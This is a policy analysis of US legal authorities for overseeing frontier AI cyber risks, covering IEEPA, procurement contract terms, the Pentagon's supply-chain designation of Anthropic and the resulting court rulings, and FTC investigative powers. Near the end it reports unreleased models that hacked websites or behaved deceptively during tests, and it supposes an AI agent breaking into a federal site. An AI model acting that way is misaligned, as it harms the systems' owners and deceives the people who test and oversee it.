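The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. It avoids the main legal problem with the June letter to Anthropic, because it covers transactions as well as exports. The government could restrict a developer's sale of a subscription to a customer in Canada without proving that anything crossed the border. But IEEPA gives the president no general power over a developer that sells only to Americans, and an exemption for "informational materials" may protect much of what developers sell abroad.

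### From a foreign threat to a binding order

Before using IEEPA, a president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat to the country's security, foreign policy or economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the president can use IEEPA only against that threat, and a new threat needs a new declaration. The president must also consult Congress where possible, explain why the measures are necessary, and report on them every six months.

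IEEPA's main provision then lets the president use instructions or licenses to investigate, regulate, compel, block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". The Treasury Department's sanctions regulations, which rest largely on IEEPA, treat contracts and services as property, so a subscription to an AI model probably counts as property too.

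The phrase "any interest" can also extend these powers to an American organization's property. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. A federal appeals court refused to release them in 2002, reasoning that the phrase concerns who could benefit from the property, not who held legal title.

IEEPA lets the president require anyone to keep records of a covered transaction, report on it under oath, and hand over contracts and other papers. Officials could ask a developer which foreign customers use its most capable model. They could probably also ask for existing cyber test results that bear on a foreign sale. As under the DPA, they probably could not require new tests. Unlike the DPA, IEEPA has no expiration date, so its reporting power could partly replace DPA surveys if Congress let the DPA lapse. A willful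 violation carries up to 20 years in prison.

Congress meant these powers to be narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* describes how presidents used an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, to regulate banks, restrict consumer credit and put a surcharge on imports. Congress then limited the older law to wartime and wrote IEEPA for other emergencies, which a House committee described as "by their nature rare and brief". But by September 2025, the research service had counted 77 IEEPA emergencies, of which 46 were still in force.

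President Obama declared a national emergency in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and President Trump renewed it in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). A president could therefore build on that emergency to address foreign hackers' use of AI, as President Biden did in October 2023, according to the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023).

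### The proposal to identify cloud customers

Biden's 2023 executive order led to the most developed plan for using IEEPA on AI. It built on Executive Order 13984, from January 2021, which addressed foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to another provider before investigators catch up. That earlier order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The 2023 order called for rules that would also require providers to report when foreign customers use their services to train certain AI models.

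The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed requiring cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities, keep records, and make foreign resellers do the same. It would also have let the Commerce secretary order providers to restrict accounts linked to a pattern of malicious use. A provider with good practices for deterring abuse could have sought an exemption from the identity checks.

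Providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) described the identity checks as "know-your-customer" procedures, like those banks follow. The training reports would have gone further, since they had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. They could have given officials months of warning before a foreign developer finished a model.

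The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Commerce secretary. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model. A size threshold would also have the same weakness as the DPA proposal, because a smaller model can be better at hacking than a larger one.

Some companies and other commenters had told the department earlier that skilled hackers would evade identity checks. That objection applies well to someone who needs one server for an afternoon, but it is weaker for a laboratory that rents thousands of chips for months, because a false name is harder to maintain through a large contract and a long series of payments. Commenters also worried that foreign customers would move to foreign providers, so American companies would lose business and officials would have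 less information.

Comments on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. When Trump rescinded the 2023 order, he removed the instruction to collect training reports. Executive Order 13984 remains in effect, and the March 2026 notice lists it among the measures taken under the cyber emergency. The Commerce Department could therefore still finalize the rule requiring identity checks, and a president could restore the training reports with a new order.

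Such a rule would have a good chance of surviving a court challenge because each duty applies only when there is a foreign customer. The Institute for Law & AI found that this use of IEEPA had been much less controversial than the DPA reporting requirement. But the government would learn nothing from the rule about an American developer that rents servers from an American provider.

### Reviews of foreign technology

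Executive Order 13873 covers foreign technology that Americans use. President Trump signed it in May 2019 and declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in information and communications technology. The order lets the Commerce Department review transactions involving technology from companies that an adversary such as China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. The department can prohibit a transaction or allow it on conditions.

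BIS took over the program in 2022, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* described the office that runs it as new and said it had done little enforcement until recently. Enforcement increased in June 2024, when the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. In January 2025, the department issued a rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Presidents Biden and Trump have both renewed the emergency behind the order.

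The department's regulations expressly cover technology integral to AI. If an American hospital chain wanted to buy an AI service from a Chinese developer, the department could demand information about the service and block the deal. It could also allow the deal on the condition that an independent laboratory test the model first. That condition would come close to compulsory pre-release testing, and it could work on foreign developers that have no interest in signing an agreement with CAISI.

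The order would be harder to apply to an open-weight model that the hospital downloaded for free, because there might be no seller to question or sale to block. The order could affect an American company that built a product on a Chinese model, but it would not ordinarily apply to OpenAI or Anthropic when they sell their own models.

### An American developer with American customers

Suppose a developer trains a model in Virginia and sells it only to American citizens and companies. The government could probably show a foreign threat, because Russian intelligence might steal the model or open an account under a false name. It would have more trouble showing the foreign interest in property that IEEPA requires, since the seller, the software and the customers would all be American.

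A developer's foreign shareholders own part of the company, not its products. Officials might still argue that this ownership is enough for IEEPA to apply, citing the broad reading of "any interest" in the Global Relief case. But if foreign shareholders were enough, IEEPA would cover ordinary domestic sales by almost every large American business. The House committee that worked on IEEPA had objected to the 1917 law because it gave presidents broad powers over the domestic economy as well as foreign commerce.

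Most developers do sell abroad, and the Institute for Law & AI suggests using those sales to create a partial licensing system. American developers would have to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions outside the country, and foreign developers would have to take specified safety measures before selling in the United States. A developer planning a worldwide launch might finish the evaluations before releasing the model anywhere, but it could also start selling the model at home while the government evaluated it for sale abroad.

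Ball and Frazier briefly dismiss IEEPA, saying that courts would probably reject such a stretched reading of the statute. They are right about using it to create a general review system for American companies. The statute fits a condition on foreign sales much better, although a developer could still invoke its exemption for information.

### Are weights and answers "informational materials"?

Under IEEPA, the president may not "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of information or informational materials in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and news feeds. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994.

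The Institute for Law & AI considers it unsettled whether the exemption covers a model's weights. A developer could argue that weights are information in a file and that the exemption covers every format. The government could reply that people read or watch the items Congress listed, while only a computer can use weights. The government's argument seems somewhat better. The government might also rely on an exception for exports restricted under an older export-control law, but Congress has since replaced most of that law with ECRA, so the exception's reach is unclear.

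A model's answers look more like publications, especially when a customer asks for an essay or a translation. Treasury's Iran sanctions regulations limit the exemption to materials that already exist at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answers only after the customer asks. The statute doesn't contain that limit, so a court might not accept it. Working attack code would be harder to fit within the exemption than an essay, because its main use is to make a computer do something.

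Two court rulings from 2020 would help a developer. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to use IEEPA to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, largely because a ban would also stop the films, photographs and other materials that people shared on it. Congress later passed a separate law aimed at TikTok. A developer could argue that cutting off foreign customers from a chatbot would also block a lot of harmless writing. Legion LegalTech made a related argument about the June restrictions on Anthropic.

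The government could answer that TikTok mostly distributes what its users create, while an AI model performs a service for the customer. This answer would be more convincing if officials restricted only a model's help with hacking than if they banned all access to the model while they tested it.

A reporting requirement would be legally safer still. The exemption limits the power to "regulate or prohibit", but elsewhere in the same section Congress wrote "investigate, regulate, or prohibit". Officials could argue that Congress deliberately left "investigate" out of the exemption, and that they may therefore ask about a foreign sale even if they can't stop it.

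### What the tariff ruling means for AI

The Supreme Court read IEEPA narrowly in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Six of the nine justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs. The administration had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight".

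The majority reasoned that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that Congress uses words such as "duty" when it lets a president impose tariffs. No president had claimed tariff power under IEEPA in the law's first half century. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls the holding narrow but significant. The Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports.

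A rule that foreign models must pass a test before Americans can buy them would fare better under this reasoning than a tariff, because it would raise no revenue. Justice Elena Kagan, writing separately for three justices, counted 99 kinds of action that IEEPA allows by combining its nine verbs with the 11 types of transaction they apply to. Kagan thought import quotas and quarantines fitted easily among them, and holding back a foreign model for testing looks a lot like a quarantine.

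Past practice also offers some support for using IEEPA to make an American developer's foreign sales conditional on testing. From 2001 until Congress passed ECRA in 2018, presidents used IEEPA to keep the export licensing system running after an older statute expired.

The ruling makes a general licensing system for American developers harder to defend. The majority described the verbs in IEEPA as ways to sanction foreign actors or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A developer that sells only to Americans doesn't fit either description. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, but the other three, including Kagan, reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. A government lawyer would therefore need a better reading of the text as well as a reason why the doctrine shouldn't apply.

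Kagan also objected that tariffs under IEEPA would let presidents escape the limits in other trade laws. A developer could make a similar argument if a president used IEEPA to avoid the public comment period that ECRA requires for controls on emerging technologies. The government's past use of IEEPA to support export controls would be a weak reply, because ECRA did not yet exist.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

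Lawyers sometimes cite one other emergency power, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606). If the president proclaims a war or another national emergency, the government can take over or close radio stations, as well as devices that emit electromagnetic radiation and are suitable as navigational aids at more than five miles. A separate provision covers wire communication, but only during a war or threat of war.

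Congress wrote these powers for wartime radio. In December 1941, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt used section 706 to let a defense board control or close stations. The Institute for Law & AI overlooks this order when it reports that nobody has used the radio power. Congress added the language on devices in 1951, during the Korean War, because enemy bombers might navigate by the devices' signals. There seems to be no precedent for applying the radio power to AI.

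The Institute notes that data center computers could arguably count as devices, since they emit radiation in the relevant range. It doubts that courts would agree, and servers would be of little use in guiding a bomber. Ball and Frazier dismiss the Communications Act as a basis for reviewing models for the same reason they dismiss IEEPA. Even if a court accepted the broad definition, section 706 would let the president seize or shut down equipment, but it does not cover testing a model or reporting what it can do.

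## What can the government require as a customer?

An agency that buys a frontier model can insist on testing it first, as any large customer can. This power doesn't depend on an emergency, an export or a regulatory statute, and it applies even to a developer that sells only to Americans. Courts would probably uphold a contract term about the model an agency is buying, but probably not one that covered every model the developer makes. In 2026 the Pentagon went much further and shut Anthropic out of defense work in a dispute over contract terms. Two courts have disagreed about whether that was lawful.

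### From statute to contract

The main statute is the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, whose stated purpose is an "economical and efficient system" for government purchasing. Under 40 U.S.C. 121, the president may issue the directives he "considers necessary to carry out" the Act.

A president who wanted developers to report cyber test results would probably start with an executive order telling agencies to require this in their contracts. The Pentagon, NASA and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, could then write a standard clause into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, can also send agencies a memorandum on what to require, and agencies can write their own clauses. Officials normally seek public comment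 on significant procurement rules before they take effect, but can postpone this step in urgent cases.

None of these documents binds a developer until it signs a contract containing the clause. An agency usually needs the other side's consent to change an existing contract, or has to wait for renewal. The company that signs may also not be the developer. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. A clause would have to require those partners to impose the same duty on Anthropic, which contract lawyers call a flow-down.

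A developer that broke the clause could lose the contract and get a bad performance record that would count against it in later bids. If it knowingly gave the government false test results to get paid, the False Claims Act would let the government recover three times its losses plus penalties. That liability is a more serious threat to a large company than the DPA's $10,000 fine.

### What agencies already ask for

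In April 2025, OMB issued two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit, before they rely on it, and then monitor it. If an agency can't examine the model, it can send the model questions and study the answers, or have the vendor run the agency's test data. Contracts must allow ongoing testing and bar vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic agency data without the agency's consent.

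A third memorandum, from December 2025, carries out President Trump's order against "woke AI". Agencies buying a language model must obtain its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how it works and its limits, and a way to report bad answers. They can also ask about its training and evaluations. The administration wanted evidence of political neutrality. An agency could use the same kind of clause to ask how often the model completes a simulated network attack, though none of the three memoranda requires that test.

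Security and incident clauses have a similar gap. A cloud service generally needs approval under the government's FedRAMP program, which checks how well the service protects federal data. A standard Pentagon clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident affecting military information or the systems that hold it. A draft AI clause that GSA published in March 2026 also included a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Because a new capability is not an incident, a developer could comply with all of these rules without mentioning that its newest model could break into hospital networks.

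The OMB memoranda on buying and using AI exempt national security systems. Trump addressed those systems in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on June 5, 2026, three days after Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help industry secure data centers and advanced AI, which could include joint testing.

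An agency has to test a model to know whether it is robust or controllable, so the memorandum gives buyers a good reason to demand access. But its instructions are for officials and create no duty for developers. "Controllable" could also mean that the model obeys its military user rather than that it is safe for everyone else. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services let the military use the AI for any lawful purpose.

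### Using contracts to pursue wider policy

The Supreme Court said in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940) that the government, like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. Courts scrutinize a president's use of contracts more closely when it aims to change how companies behave in general.

The leading case favoring presidents is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided in 1979. President Carter had asked businesses to follow voluntary limits on wage and price increases, and then made compliance a condition of large federal contracts. The court upheld the condition because it had a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency, since lower prices would save the government money. It added that it was not writing the president "a blank check".

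President Carter took standards that were voluntary for the rest of the economy and made them compulsory for companies that wanted federal business. A president could try the same with the voluntary AI testing framework under Executive Order 14409.

Several courts have since read the Act more narrowly. In September 2021, President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19, arguing that healthier workers would miss fewer days and finish federal projects on time. Three federal appeals courts refused to let the government enforce the order against the states and businesses that had challenged it. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Act lets a president make the government's purchasing system more efficient, but not the contractors' own operations. The Eleventh Circuit said such a broad mandate needed clearer authority from Congress. It also cited a procurement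 law that allows restrictive conditions "only to the extent necessary to satisfy the needs" of the agency, unless another law authorizes them.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the vaccine order but later withdrew its decision as moot because Biden had ended the mandate. It ruled in *Nebraska v. Su* in 2024 that the Act did not authorize a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers, though other appeals courts upheld the same wage rule. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters. A developer could therefore sue in a court that reads the Act narrowly, even though *Kahn* is still binding in the D.C. Circuit.

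### A clause about the model the government buys

Suppose an agency's contract says the agency will not use a new version of a model until CAISI has tested it for three weeks. The contract also requires the developer to supply a copy without safeguards, hand over its own cyber test results, and report any serious jailbreak within 72 hours. The agency would have little trouble defending these terms, even under the vaccine rulings, because it needs to know whether software on its own networks can attack them or help an intruder.

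The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before military use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't supervise the work. Because the company can't alter a model once the military has installed it, each replacement goes through the same process.

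This clause would protect the public less than it protects the agency. It would delay the agency's use of the model but not the developer's launch, so criminals might have the model while CAISI was still testing it. The government's version can also differ from the commercial one. Claude Gov, for example, has fewer safeguards, and its usage policy allows offensive cyber operations. By testing it, CAISI would learn a lot about what the underlying model can do but less about how well the public version's safeguards work.

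An agency could narrow the gap by asking for results on every version built from the same underlying model, since a weakness in one version might affect the others. It could also set rules for protecting the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could study the model federal employees rely on. Both requirements still concern the product the agency is buying.

### A clause about every model the company releases

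A broader clause would bar developers from selling to the government unless they submit every frontier model for testing before release, including models no agency wants to buy. This would come close to the licensing system that Executive Order 14409 disclaims, at least for companies that want federal customers.

The government could defend it under *Kahn*, because Carter's standards covered contractors' prices generally, not just what they charged the government. Officials could argue that a dangerous model raises the government's costs whoever buys it, because agencies then have to defend their own networks against it. They might add that a developer's record on its other models helps show whether agencies can rely on the one they are buying.

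The first of these arguments has the same weakness as the case for the vaccine order. Almost any harm to the country eventually costs the government money, so a president could use that reasoning to regulate almost anything a contractor does. The record of a developer's other models is more relevant to the purchase, but it better justifies asking bidders a few questions than requiring them to hand over every unreleased model. A court in Washington might uphold the broad clause under *Kahn*, but the Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits probably would not. A judge might also ask why the condition was necessary if the agency never planned to use the models.

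Congress could remove most of this doubt by authorizing the conditions in another statute, which the procurement law allows. In the annual defense law for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys and to write them into contracts. That gives the Pentagon a stronger basis for requiring contractors to protect models from theft and tampering, but it doesn't authorize testing everything a developer sells to the public.

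### Shutting a company out

An agency that can't get the terms it wants can buy from someone else. Exclusion is more severe because it stops a company from competing for future work. Under the ordinary exclusion procedures, called suspension and debarment, officials need a cause such as fraud or serious failure on a contract. They must give the company notice and a chance to respond, and may exclude it only to protect the government, not to punish it. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years.

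Two newer laws let officials act faster against a "supply chain risk". In 2010, Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252, out of concern that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. It lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives every agency head a similar power, in 41 U.S.C. 4713, and covers more kinds of technology. It also has a separate process for orders that can exclude a supplier from several agencies or the whole government.

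### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was an established defense supplier when the dispute began. It had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

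When Hegseth threatened to use the DPA at the February 24, 2026, meeting, he also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it agreed by 5:00 p.m. on February 27. Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that some observers saw a tension between the two threats, since the designation implied that Claude was a danger to national defense and using the DPA implied that it was essential to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26.

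The next afternoon, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that makes boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

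On March 4, Anthropic received formal notice in two letters, one under each supply-chain statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The government had not used the separate process for a wider exclusion order. On March 2, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, had written the four-page memorandum that called the company an unacceptable threat. On the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract.

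Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit. It filed there and in federal district court in San Francisco on March 9.

### The ruling in San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the section concerns hidden attacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

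The Pentagon's technical argument also failed. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no access to installed models, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Government lawyers then argued that the company might poison a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it, and that other AI suppliers posed the same technical risk.

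The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures were not available but didn't discuss any, though section 3252 requires him to. Pentagon rules require the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who runs research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

### The ruling in Washington

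The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government. On April 8, it declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, it upheld the designation 2–1.

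The 2018 law defines the risk more broadly. It covers what "any person" might do, not just an adversary, and after listing sabotage and malicious functions, it adds ways to "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that manipulating something can simply mean controlling it skillfully, so the law covers "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". That quotation comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

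Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk if it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary over Congress's own account of the threat. Henderson's reading seems stronger, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage. But Congress left out the word "adversary", which gives the majority's reading some real support.

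The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. Lin had found that the refusals in one such case occurred because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Lin also found that an Anthropic executive had asked about the operation but that nobody at the company had tried to stop it.

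Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would take the case. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch, which is a short record to predict from. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and Claude is officially barred from the Pentagon's systems and from its contractors' work on them. Lin ruled against the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's order to contractors, and most of the agencies that carried out Trump's ban.

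### Retaliation

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its speech, even if they could have stopped buying from it for another reason. Lin found strong evidence of punishment in the government's statements. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in a post, and Michael wrote in a memorandum that the risk had grown partly because the company was being hostile "through the press". The D.C. Circuit, however, found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation.

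Under either ruling, an agency can decline to buy a model because the developer won't let anyone test it. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Officials take a much bigger legal risk if they announce a penalty on social media, cite the company's public criticism, and extend the penalty to business unrelated to the contract.

The Washington ruling may still encourage a tougher approach to testing. If a developer refused to let the Pentagon test a model before installing it, officials could argue that the refusal created a supply chain risk, whatever the developer's motive. That argument would be weak, because the law requires a risk that someone will manipulate a product, and withholding a model from testers doesn't change how it works. The argument would be even weaker for a model that the Pentagon didn't plan to use.

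### Due process

A company has no general right to a federal contract, but it has a right to be considered for one on the same terms as others. If the government takes away that right and also damages the company's reputation, the Fifth Amendment normally requires it to first give the company notice and a chance to respond. In August 2026, the D.C. Circuit applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". According to Lin's order, the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the decision became final.

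Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to the same treatment because the Pentagon had shown no urgent need to act without it. Notice would also have let Anthropic explain within a day that it had no way to switch off an installed model, and the Pentagon might then have dropped its main argument before it reached a judge.

The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. The 2018 law lets an agency act first and hear from the company later when there is an urgent national security need, and the company can wait months for a decision. Anthropic told the court on June 4, three months after the designation took effect, that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration.

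An agency that wanted to exclude a developer over cyber testing would be safer giving the developer notice first. If CAISI found a serious flaw in a model, officials could stop using that model the same day, share the test results with the developer, and wait for its reply before deciding on a wider exclusion.

### How much leverage does purchasing give?

Federal sales alone probably give the government little leverage over a leading developer. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In August 2025, the company agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1, which suggests that it wanted users and credibility more than the revenue. A developer in that position could refuse a testing clause without losing much money.

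The government may also need the developer more than the developer needs it. Hegseth himself praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos while the Pentagon was still defending the designation in court. A threat to stop buying is less credible when officials want the model to protect their own networks.

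But Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the yearly ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. Much of that risk came from other businesses. Over 100 alarmed corporate customers contacted the company, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract.

The government could use some of that influence lawfully by barring contractors from using untested models in federal work. An aircraft maker could then use an untested model to plan its advertising but not to write software for a military plane. Many more companies would want tested models, so developers would have a stronger reason to cooperate than federal sales alone provide. The rule would still concern the quality and security of what the government buys, unlike Hegseth's order to cut all commercial ties.

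## Which regulators can demand information about AI cyber risks?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can make developers answer questions about their newest models even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. Most other regulators learn about cyber risks only after an incident, and usually from the victim. If an AI agent broke into a federal website, the agency that runs the site would have to report the breach within an hour of noticing it, but no federal law would clearly require the agent's developer to report anything.

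### Questions without a suspected violation

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) lets the Commission order companies to file reports or answer written questions about their business, conduct, practices and management. It covers most companies, but not banks or common carriers such as telephone companies. The Commission mainly uses these orders to study an industry, but can also use the answers in a later enforcement case.

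AI developers have already received such orders. In January 2024, the Commission asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet about investments linking AI developers to cloud providers. In September 2025, it asked seven companies about companion chatbots, including how the companies test for harm before release.

The second inquiry is a useful precedent for asking about cyber capabilities. The Commission could ask each developer which simulated attacks its models can complete, how long the attacks take, and whether safeguards were on during the tests. Section 6(b) doesn't depend on a sale, so the questions could cover models that a developer keeps for its own use. Unlike the DPA, Section 6(b) doesn't expire or require the Commission to connect its questions to national defense. But neither law clearly lets the government require new tests.

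These inquiries can also be slow. The Commission published its report on the 2024 orders a year after sending them, although its staff could read the answers much sooner. The Commission needs clearance from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it can put identical questions to ten or more companies. It can avoid this step by questioning nine or fewer, which would be enough to cover the leading American developers.

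The Commission would probably need help to interpret the answers, because it has far less experience with cyber operations than the NSA. Its confidentiality rules make it easier to share company secrets with law-enforcement agencies than with testers such as CAISI.

### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC would have a strong case against a developer that advertised a model as useless to hackers when its own tests showed that the model could help them.

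Unfairness is harder to prove. The Commission must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The victims don't have to be the company's customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled against a company whose website let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Many of the victims had never used the site. The Commission could similarly argue that a developer acted unfairly if it released a model with weak safeguards and criminals used it to steal patients' records from a hospital.

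The current Commission has been wary of applying that theory to AI. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier settlement with Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, now the Commission's chair, had objected to the case in 2024, arguing that a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. A developer could quote this objection if the Commission accused it of helping hackers. The objection would help less if the developer's own agent broke into a website during testing, because no customer would have misused anything.

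When the Commission suspects a violation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. A company can ask the Commission to narrow or withdraw it. If the company still refuses to comply, the Commission has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

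The FTC opened its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the investigation became public on September 30, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. In several of these incidents, unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively during tests.

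On October 14, the Commission sent each company a civil investigative demand more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the Commission asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The Commission relied on its authority over unfair or deceptive practices. The request for marketing materials suggests that officials wanted to compare what customers were told with what the companies knew.

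Twelve days later, the Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The Commission also planned to send demands to more organizations.

OpenAI said it would "engage constructively with the FTC," according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public, warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had also told investors to expect a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. Curi thought the testimony demands appeared to confirm this, but the evidence is mixed because OpenAI received a document demand of similar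 length and people at other companies also have to testify.

Officials should be able to learn a lot from the documents about past incidents, and something about what the models involved can do. They are less likely to learn what a model can do if it hasn't been involved in an incident.

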